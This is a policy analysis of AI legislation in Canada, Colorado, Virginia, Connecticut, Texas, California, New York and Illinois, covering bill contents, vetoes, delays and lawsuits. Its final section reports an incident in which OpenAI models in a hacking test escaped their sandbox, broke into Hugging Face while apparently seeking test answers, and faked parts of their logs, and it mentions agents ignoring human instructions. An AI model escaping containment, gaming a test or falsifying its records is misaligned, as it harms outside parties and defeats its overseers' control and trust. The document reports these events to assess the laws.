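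Bill C-36 followed on 15 June. It would replace the privacy law for businesses, with fines of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue and new rights against automated decision-making. Those rights might help an applicant whom a hiring tool ranks unfairly, but they will probably not take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). Gowling WLG notes that C-36 has no equivalent of AIDA and regards the separation of privacy from AI as deliberate.

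| Bill | Introduced | Subject | Outcome, or position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-11 | November 2020 | Business privacy | Died at the 2021 election |
| C-27 | June 2022 | Business privacy and AIDA | Died at prorogation in January 2025 |
| C-63 | February 2024 | Online harms | Died at the same prorogation |
| C-34 | June 2026 | Social media and chatbots | In committee, with amendments due in the new year |
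| C-36 | June 2026 | Business privacy | MPs have begun to examine it |

Of the two live bills, C-34 is further along. The House debated it in October and sent it to the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. By 5 December the committee had one day of testimony left, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The Liberals now have a majority and can vote down any amendment, so the bill will very likely pass in some form. The main threats are an early election and a court ruling against the age ban.

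C-36 is moving more slowly. *Le projet de loi C-36 à l’étude* (Morin, 2026) reports that MPs were only beginning to study it around 1 December, and that the Bloc Québécois agreed with its principle but objected to how the new regulator would answer to the government. The bill was therefore probably still at second reading.

Both bills repeat faults that critics found in AIDA. C-34 leaves dozens of important matters to later regulations, including the criteria for exempting a platform from the age ban, as the law professor Michael Geist (2026) complains in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*. A Conservative MP cited government estimates that the new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would need 12 to 18 months or more to start operating, so the ban could start well before any exemptions. The same commission would take over enforcing privacy law under C-36. The campaign group OpenMedia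 objects in *Fix Bill C-36* that the commission would report to Solomon, whose job includes attracting AI investment. Brandusescu and Sieber made nearly the same complaint about ISED's role under AIDA.

These faults have not stopped C-34 or C-36 so far, which is some evidence that they didn't stop AIDA. A government with a majority can pass a bill despite vague terms and an awkwardly placed regulator. The evidence would be stronger if both bills had already passed and if C-34 were not about protecting children online, which few MPs want to vote against.

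### What the shooting changed

The government had already planned an online harms bill before February, and much of C-34 came from C-63, the bill that died with AIDA in January 2025. C-63, which was mainly about social media, also had a duty to act responsibly and a Digital Safety Commission. Nobody had finished a replacement for AIDA when the shooting happened. In Kingdon's terms, the online harms proposal was ready, and whatever attention the shooting created went to it.

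The shooting therefore probably changed only a little of what the legislation covers. The chatbot rules are the main addition to the older plan, and the protocol for users who may turn violent is the part that follows most directly from what OpenAI disclosed. Even the shooting's influence on these rules is uncertain, because suicide and self-harm were already reasons to regulate chatbots, and California had passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025. A draft of the Canadian bill from January 2026 would resolve most of the uncertainty. If it already covered chatbots and violence, the shooting made the bill more urgent but changed little of its text.

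Politicians have also cited Tumbler Ridge for purposes not closely related to its connection with AI. Marc Miller, the minister in charge of C-34, mentioned it at committee while arguing that online hate has real-world consequences. The bill's most prominent measure is an age limit on social media accounts, which has little to do with when an AI company should warn the police.

There is less sign that the shooting made Parliament faster. C-34 was introduced in June and waited more than four months for its main debate. Just before that debate, young people and other supporters were still asking for a stronger bill (Griffin, 2026, *‘Waiting too long’*). The summer break accounts for some of the wait. But *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes* (Global News) reports that in June the government cut off debate to pass C-22, which gives police easier access to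 digital data. C-22 was further along, so the comparison is uneven, but the government clearly could hurry a bill it considered urgent. C-34 did reach committee hearings in about five months, compared with 15 for C-27, though the Liberals' majority could explain most of that difference.

The deadly event, which had an AI connection, may still have persuaded the cabinet to introduce C-34 in June rather than wait until autumn, though outsiders cannot check this. But the law that followed was narrow and left Canada no closer to general duties for AI in hiring or lending.

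### The autumn alarm over frontier AI

In September 2026, warnings about the dangers of advanced AI and reports of AI agents ignoring human instructions caused alarm in many countries. At home, Solomon responded mostly by pointing to what he was already doing. When reporters asked on 23 September whether Canada was leading on AI safety, he cited domestic legislation, such as the proposed chatbot rules, and $150 million for Bengio's work on safer AI (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026).

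By November he was speaking more directly about the risk. He called the alignment problem, in which an AI system does something other than what its makers intended, "a real concern", according to *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’* (Jäger, 2026). Domestically, he listed the privacy bill, the digital regulator and another $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body set up in 2024 that studies and tests models, but no law on frontier models. (Jäger attributes the $150 million for Bengio to Canada and Germany together.)

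In a larger change, Carney and Solomon proposed an international Technology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which governments created in 2009 after the financial crisis. Countries would use it to cooperate on testing models, reporting incidents and deciding on releases. On 3 December Solomon said the board was needed very quickly, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*.

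Canada has good reason to go to other governments first, because most frontier developers are outside Canada and a rule that only Canada applied might just delay products there. But an international board can take years to set up, and its decisions would bind companies only if national laws backed them. Champagne's November 2023 amendments would have put duties on developers of general-purpose AI under Canadian law. Three years later, models are far more capable and the public is much more alarmed, but the government has not proposed to restore those duties.

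## Colorado's AI Act and similar bills in Virginia, Connecticut and Texas

Canada's AI bill never left committee, but Colorado's legislature passed a comprehensive one in four weeks. The act was then replaced before companies had to comply with it. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the state Senate, introduced SB 24-205 on 10 April 2024. Both chambers had passed it by 8 May, the last day of the session, and Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, signed it on 17 May. Companies were to start complying on 1 February 2026. The replacement, SB 26-189, is weaker and is due to apply from 1 January 2027.

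### What the 2024 act required

The central duty required anyone who developed or deployed a high-risk AI system to take "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Algorithmic discrimination covered software that unlawfully disfavoured people because of race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic, even if nobody intended that effect.

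Reasonable care is a vague standard, so the act tied it to specific steps, listed in *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). If a company had taken those steps, a court would assume it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise (a "rebuttable presumption").

In the earlier hiring example, the software firm would have had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks, and give the supermarket the documents needed for the supermarket's impact assessment. If the firm learned that its tool had probably discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its customers. The supermarket would also have had to check the tool for discrimination every year, let applicants correct wrong data, and let rejected applicants appeal to a person where technically feasible.

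Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. Insurers and many banks counted as compliant if they followed comparable rules for their industry. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from some of the duties.

### Signed "with reservations"

Rodriguez and James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, wrote identical bills as a model for other states. As Colorado's bill neared its final votes, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, announced that he would veto Maroney's. Rodriguez went ahead with his. The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* recounts that Polis's administration had wanted him to settle for a task force, while the attorney general's office had worried that the bill was too weak.

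Polis signed the act but objected to its "complex compliance regime" and to states regulating AI one by one. He also complained that the act regulated the results of AI systems regardless of intent, whereas, he said, discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct. That description is debatable, since American employment law has allowed claims over unintended disparate impact since the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* quotes him naming the "long timeline for implementation" among the features that made the bill acceptable. He wanted legislators and companies to use that time to change the act.

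A companion act, HB 24-1468, set up the formal review by turning an existing task force on facial recognition into one on AI. Without waiting for that review, a group of trade associations complained in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), sent a week after the signing, that most of their concerns remained unaddressed. By mid-June Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez himself had publicly promised to revise the act and said they were open to delaying it. Companies therefore had good reason to hold off spending money on compliance in the summer of 2024.

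### The amendments that failed and the delay that passed

The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force had 26 members, including legislators, company representatives, union officials and consumer advocates, and met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. Its *Report and Recommendations* (2025) lists a handful of fairly minor changes that the members agreed on and others they thought they could settle, such as a sharper definition of a consequential decision. The members firmly disagreed about the duty of care, including whether to keep one at all. They also disagreed about how much a tool had to influence a decision before the act applied, and whether companies should get a chance to fix violations before facing the attorney general.

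Rodriguez introduced an amending bill, SB 25-318, on 28 April 2025, nine days before the session ended. It would have dropped the duty of reasonable care. It would also have delayed the Act's start to 2027, and to 2029 for certain small businesses, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *What's Next After Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law*. The technology industry still opposed it. At the committee hearing on 5 May, the president of the Colorado Bankers Association argued that the bill's wording would cover every card payment a bank approved or declined. A union lobbyist, Kjersten Forseth, replied that industry had received 90% of what it wanted and its members could not agree on the rest. Rodriguez asked the committee to shelve the bill, which it did by 5 votes to 2, according to The Colorado Sun's *Attempt to tweak Colorado's first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is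 killed* (2025).

The same day, Polis, Weiser and several other prominent Democrats asked the legislature to delay the act until January 2027. The next night, some House members tried to attach a delay to SB 25-322, an unrelated bill on technical changes to the attorney general's office. Brianna Titone, a Democratic sponsor of the 2024 act, talked until that bill died too, according to Government Technology (2025). Polis's office also told the Reason Foundation that he supported a federal pause on state AI laws.

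He got another chance in August, when he called legislators back to fill a $750 million hole in the state budget and added the AI act to the agenda. They considered several proposals:

- A Republican senator, Mark Baisley, proposed outright repeal, which a Senate committee rejected 3–2 on 21 August, as the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25B-008* (2025) records.
- A House bill began as a set of disclosure rules, and a committee cut it down to a delay until October 2026. One of its sponsors cited a $1.5 million estimate of what the 2024 act would cost Aurora's public schools.
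- Rodriguez and Titone proposed to replace much of the 2024 act with duties to explain how a system works and whether it might discriminate.

On Sunday 24 August, Rodriguez seemed to have a deal on the last of these. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that it was collapsing by Monday morning, mainly over how liable developers and deployers should be when their technology leads to discrimination. Rodriguez told the Senate that technology companies had decided overnight that they preferred the 2024 act to the compromise. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, replied that the deal "fell short" (both in Kiowa County Press). Rodriguez then amended the bill to only delay the act's start to 30 June 2026. It passed the House 48–14 and the Senate 29–3. By The Colorado Sun's (2025) count, all but two of the 17 votes against came from Democrats, some of whom accused their colleagues of giving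 in to the industry.

### The xAI lawsuit and the replacement

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April 2026. It argued, among other things, that the 2024 act violated free speech by forcing developers to build the state's views on race and diversity into their models. The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. In its press release, the department (2026) argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended disparities between groups but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. The law firm Proskauer believes this was the federal government's first attempt to strike down a state AI law since President Trump's executive order against such laws.

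Three days later, a magistrate judge paused enforcement because all the parties, including Colorado's attorney general, had asked for it. Under the terms in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser*, Weiser may not open an investigation into violations of the 2024 act, or of any replacement passed in the same session, that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after the state finishes writing its detailed rules. So far, then, the lawsuit has delayed the act through Colorado's consent. No judge has ruled on the constitutional arguments, so it is hard to know how strong they were.

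In March, Polis had already released a replacement framework that dropped bias audits and detailed risk-reduction plans in favour of notices to consumers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). A working group he had convened negotiated the terms. Rodriguez introduced them as SB 26-189 on 1 May, and Polis signed the bill on 14 May. Its sponsors included Baisley, who had proposed repeal in August, and Titone, who had blocked a proposed delay by prolonging debate.

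| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | No duty of care; notices, explanations and human review instead |
| Developers | Documents for deployers, a public summary of high-risk systems, reports of discrimination risks within 90 days | Documents on intended uses, training data, known limits and human review; notice of important updates |
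| Deployers | Risk management programme, impact assessment, yearly review, public statement, reports of discrimination | Records kept for at least three years |
| Telling people | Notice when AI is a substantial factor in an important decision | Notice beforehand, which may be a prominent public posting; explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision |
| Challenging a decision | Correction of data; human review if technically feasible | Correction of factual errors; human review if "commercially reasonable" |
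| Small deployers | Exempt from some duties below 50 employees | No such exemption |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem, until 2030 |
| Final votes | Senate 28–7, House 41–22 | Senate 34–1, House 57–6 |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records the votes and most of the new duties. Under the new act, a supermarket no longer has to check whether its hiring tool discriminates, as the 2024 act required. A rejected applicant can find out what part the tool played, have factual errors corrected and ask for a trained person to reconsider. But an applicant who sees one rejection usually cannot tell whether the tool turns away, say, older people in general, which is the problem the 2024 act's checks addressed.

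The new act still puts some legal pressure on companies. The signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), confirms that applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law and directs courts to divide fault between developer and deployer. It also voids contracts in which one party agrees to cover the other's liability for that other party's own discriminatory acts, unless the deployer used the tool in a way the developer did not intend. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time.

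### The same idea in three other states

Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, HB 2094, in early 2025. It would have required reasonable care, risk programmes and impact assessments for high-risk systems from July 2026. It was narrower than Colorado's act because it applied only where the AI's output was the principal basis for a decision. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it that March. He wrote that the framework was too rigid for a fast-moving industry, would reduce jobs and investment in the state, and would hurt small firms without legal departments most. He also thought existing laws already protected consumers. The Democrats' majorities were too narrow to override the veto.

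In Connecticut, Maroney's SB 2, which would have imposed duties much like Colorado's, passed the Senate 24–12 in 2024. House leaders never called a vote after Governor Lamont threatened a veto. Maroney's softened 2025 bill passed the Senate 32–4, but the House again did not vote on it. Lamont, a Democrat, worried about driving away companies and did not want each state writing its own rules.

In Texas, Republican state representative Giovanni Capriglione filed the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA), a bill modelled on Colorado's, in December 2024. Business groups and free-market organisations objected to the costs, and in March 2025 Capriglione replaced it with HB 149, which removed impact assessments and the duty of care for private companies. HB 149 bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, to encourage self-harm or crime, or to produce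 certain sexual images, and adds some duties for public bodies. Under the law, a disparate impact alone does not prove intent to discriminate. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025, and it took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026.

A Texas supermarket could therefore use the hiring tool without testing it, and would break this law only if it meant to discriminate. Polis had preferred an approach close to this when he complained that Colorado's act ignored intent. The rule is much easier for honest companies to follow, but it does little about the problem that worried Rodriguez, because a hiring tool trained on old data can discriminate without anyone intending it.

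Party control explains little here. Polis and Lamont were Democrats with Democratic legislatures, and each resisted a bill that a senior Democratic legislator had written. All the governors who resisted worried about losing business to other states, so each failure strengthened the case against similar legislation elsewhere. After Lamont stopped Connecticut's bill and Youngkin vetoed Virginia's, the president of the Colorado Technology Association could tell senators that Colorado was the only state with such a law.

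### Repaired or worn down?

One reading of Colorado is that legislators passed a flawed law in a hurry and eventually fixed it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Polis to veto the bill, arguing that nobody had first worked out which harms existing law failed to cover. Four weeks is a short time to write rules for nearly every large employer, lender and landlord in a state. Some objections concerned real drafting problems, such as what counted as a substantial factor, and even Rodriguez accepted that the text needed work. The replacement passed almost unanimously. Rodriguez presented it as a law that lets people learn why software turned them down and correct mistakes (Colorado Senate Democrats, *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*).

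On the other reading, the 2024 act was sound enough to try, but sustained opposition from companies kept it from being tried. Consumer Reports had called for a stronger act, and joined other groups in listing the provisions that legislators had to keep. Industry rejected compromises in May and August 2025, even though the first dropped the duty of care. The act never applied, so nobody knows what it would have cost or how much discrimination it would have prevented.

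The changes fit the second reading somewhat better. If the main problem had been bad drafting, legislators could have tightened the definitions and exemptions, where the task force thought agreement was possible, and kept the duty of care. Instead they removed the duty, which the two sides had disputed from the start. The near-unanimous vote is weaker evidence of a successful repair than it looks, because by May 2026 the act's defenders faced a federal lawsuit and a start date only weeks away that their own governor opposed.

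But attrition doesn't explain why repeal failed, or why the new act has clauses on liability, the subject over which the August deal had collapsed. More importantly, Polis might well have vetoed the original act without the long delay, a possibility the second reading tends to overlook. He listed the long timeline among his reasons for signing, so the delay that gave opponents time to fight the act may also have been needed to get it signed.

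The outcome fits Downs's issue-attention cycle, but fading public interest doesn't seem to have caused it. Colorado companies and the governor objected to the costs before the act became law, and Rodriguez thought public distrust of AI was growing every year.

### How a long lead time helps opponents

Opponents of an enacted law need to win only once before it takes effect. Suppose they have a 30% chance of stopping or gutting it in any one legislative session. The law then has a 70% chance of surviving one session, but only a 34% chance of surviving three. Under Colorado's original timetable, opponents had the full 2025 regular session, the August special session and the first weeks of the 2026 session. Postponement to June gave them the rest of the 2026 session as well. The 30% is a guess and the attempts aren't really independent, but more sessions before a law starts fairly clearly lower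 its chance of surviving.

A delay is also easier to pass than a repeal because it attracts people who want to repeal the law, people who want to improve it and people who want more time. In August 2025 a Senate committee did not advance a repeal, but five days later a delay won more than three-quarters of the votes cast in the House.

Each delay also reduces the pressure to compromise. In August 2025, companies that disliked both the deal and the existing act could hope for a postponement, which they got. Titone had warned that if negotiators get too much slack they "cut the rope and run away" (Wilson, *Amended AI bill proposes to delay implementation of 2024 law*). The eventual agreement came in May 2026, in the last regular session before the act was due to start, though the lawsuit and the governor's working group had also changed the bargaining by then.

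A delayed start also means that nobody depends on the law yet. Nobody had used the 2024 act to overturn an unfair rejection, so nobody stood to lose a right they had relied on, while companies could point to compliance costs they expected soon. The politics can change during the delay, too. When Polis signed the act, Joe Biden was president, and a Justice Department lawsuit on these grounds would have been very unlikely.

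Still, a short lead time has its own problems. Companies need detailed rules before they can comply, and by late April 2026 Weiser had not finalised any, almost two years after the signing. One remedy is to phase the duties in, with simple notices first and impact assessments later, so that at least part of the law is working when opponents return. Another is to choose a start date that falls before the next regular session. Texas's act had about six months between signature and start, and the legislature's next regular session was not until 2027. (It also had far fewer enemies left by then, so the timing can't take all the credit.)

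Colorado's new act follows the second course. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, before the legislature reconvenes, so only a special session could have changed it first. Because of the court order, however, the act's first months will probably pass without any enforcement. The state has until 1 January to adopt its rules, and if it takes all of that time, xAI can wait until 29 January to ask for an injunction. As of mid-November, the docket showed no such request. If xAI does ask, the attorney general would have to wait for a ruling and could act only on violations that occur more than two weeks after it. Polis and Weiser both leave office in January because of term limits, and their successors will decide how hard to defend the act.

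## California and New York: a vetoed safety bill and the narrower laws that passed

Colorado's AI Act applied to employers, lenders and landlords across the state, and many of them fought it. In the same months of 2024, California's legislature was working on SB 1047, which would have applied to a handful of AI developers and the data centres they rent. It passed both chambers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws much like SB 53.

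### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered an AI model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered new models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill applied to these models regardless of how they were used.

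The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) aimed to prevent "critical harms", which it defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little supervision and did something that would be a serious crime for a person.

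Before training a model, a developer would have had to set up protections against its theft, write a detailed safety protocol, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves, so a company that published its model openly would not have had to recall it.

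The developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm before releasing it, and could not have released it if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Operators of large data centres would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

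The liability provisions rested on a duty of reasonable care, as Colorado's act did. The attorney general could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. A developer would not have faced this fine just for failing to publish its protocol.

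### The veto

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, supported the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Anthropic did not endorse it but told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed it, as Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. The state chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), said the bill would have stifled innovation. Eight members of Congress from California also asked Newsom to stop it and, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, called the concerns behind it "hypothetical".

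The state Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May 2024. The 80-member Assembly passed it on 28 August with 48 votes in favour (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024), and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day.

Newsom (2024) argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, issued on 29 September, that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it selected models by cost and size, and smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting,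 and accepted that the state might have to act alone.

SB 1047 is evidence against the view that AI bills stall because they cover too many industries. It demanded a great deal of the few companies it covered, but placed no duties on supermarkets, banks or hospitals that merely used AI. One of Newsom's objections was that it did not classify AI systems by how people used them, which Colorado's act did. A few companies with a lot at stake and a governor who shared some of their worries were enough to stop it.

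Newsom's objection to selecting models by size doesn't seem to have been decisive. SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same threshold as the vetoed bill, 10^26 operations, and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. These criteria come no closer to measuring the danger of a particular model. The bills differ far more in the duties they impose than in how they select models, so the strictness of the vetoed bill's duties was probably the bigger obstacle.

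### From expert review to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li would help the state design "workable guardrails", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published its final report in June 2025, recommending transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Under its "trust but verify" approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, and the government checks what they say.

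Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a smaller bill, mainly about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the Senate had passed that version 37–0. On 9 July he added transparency duties drawn from the working group's recommendations, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that he took the group's report as approval to go ahead.

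Wiener then removed or weakened some of the expanded bill's stricter parts to satisfy opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes. They removed yearly outside audits, which would not have started until 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Several types of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm, and contractors lost their whistleblower protection.

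Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The table compares the vetoed bill with the enacted text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, plus some fine-tuned versions | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
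| Who has the main duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model |
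| Shutdown capability | Required before training | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat; damages as well | $1 million per violation |

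SB 53 lets each large developer write its own framework, but the attorney general can fine a developer that violates its framework. The law is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because a large developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document even if nobody is hurt.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. The original version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

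Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment passed the state Senate 58–1 in January, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026. The amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also delayed enforcement until 1 January 2027. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

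MultiState (2025) had predicted that Newsom's signature would make it politically safer for Hochul to sign, and that matching California's law would help answer complaints about inconsistent state rules. Hochul did sign, and the amendment brought the two laws closer together, but this doesn't establish that she signed for those reasons.

New York's procedure probably saved time. Newsom could only sign or veto the bill as passed, so a compromise took another bill and another year. Hochul could ask for amendments as a condition of signing, and the legislature approved them within three months. The two states ended up with similar laws, so the procedure seems to have affected the speed more than the content.

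Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York does (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It passed the House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously in May 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald.

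The Illinois law's whistleblower rules and some of its disclosure duties take effect on 1 January 2027, but its requirements for safety frameworks and audits do not take effect until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### How SB 53 handled its first serious incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.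 Mission Local reported that about 700 AI agents took part.

California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Most of the law's categories of critical incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining category covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except during a test designed to elicit deception.

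The attack arguably belonged in this last category, because the agents had faked parts of their activity logs and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could reply that the attack did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and the state evidently did not think the law applied.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and he is probably right. The bill would have required a report when a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested, or when technical controls failed critically, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The event did not need to have injured anyone. A report on the July attack might not have changed much, because Hugging Face had already stopped it and made it public. An earlier report could have been more useful, since OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May.

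Other evidence on compliance is thin. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI may have broken the law by releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Office of Emergency Services' first yearly summary of incidents is not due until 2027.

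Attorney General Rob Bonta has relied at least partly on older laws. After an investigation and a subpoena, he sued OpenAI in mid-November, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The first page of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute (California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). A violation of SB 53 could still matter, because the unfair competition law covers business practices that break other laws.

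The attack did change OpenAI's public position. In August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al. 2026) defends the law as a first step that will produce evidence for later rules. One of the working group's leaders is a coauthor, which may make the paper more favorable to the law. Even so, it argues that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

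### Was the veto fight itself a focusing event?

The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois had passed their frontier AI laws before the public heard about the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53's opening findings mention the working group's report, legislative hearings and advances in AI capabilities, but no accident. These laws came from a failed first attempt, expert review, a smaller second bill, and states copying each other.

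Someone who thinks safety laws need a focusing event could reply that the fight over SB 1047 served as one. The veto was sudden and widely reported, and it came amid growing public alarm about AI. Without that fight, California probably wouldn't have passed SB 53 in 2025. Newsom had promised to keep working on the problem and had appointed his own experts, so vetoing a bill based on their advice would have been embarrassing.

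But Birkland's definition requires an event that does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible. The veto did neither, and people in the industry and the legislature had been arguing about the same risks for months. If a veto counts, almost any controversial law can be traced to a focusing event, and the theory no longer rules anything out. Kingdon's account fits better, because specialists kept rewriting a proposal until the governor would accept it. Public alarm may well have helped, but it had been building since ChatGPT's release in 2022, and three states that borrowed from each other are too few to show how much it helped.

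A more serious objection is that these laws passed because they required so little. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California traded away safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. According to SB 53's own findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company large enough to face it.

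In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) also criticised late changes that narrowed the whistleblower protections. "Illusion" is too strong, because employees left out of those protections can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations of SB 53. But the general law mainly protects people who report lawbreaking, and an AI system can be dangerous without breaking any law.

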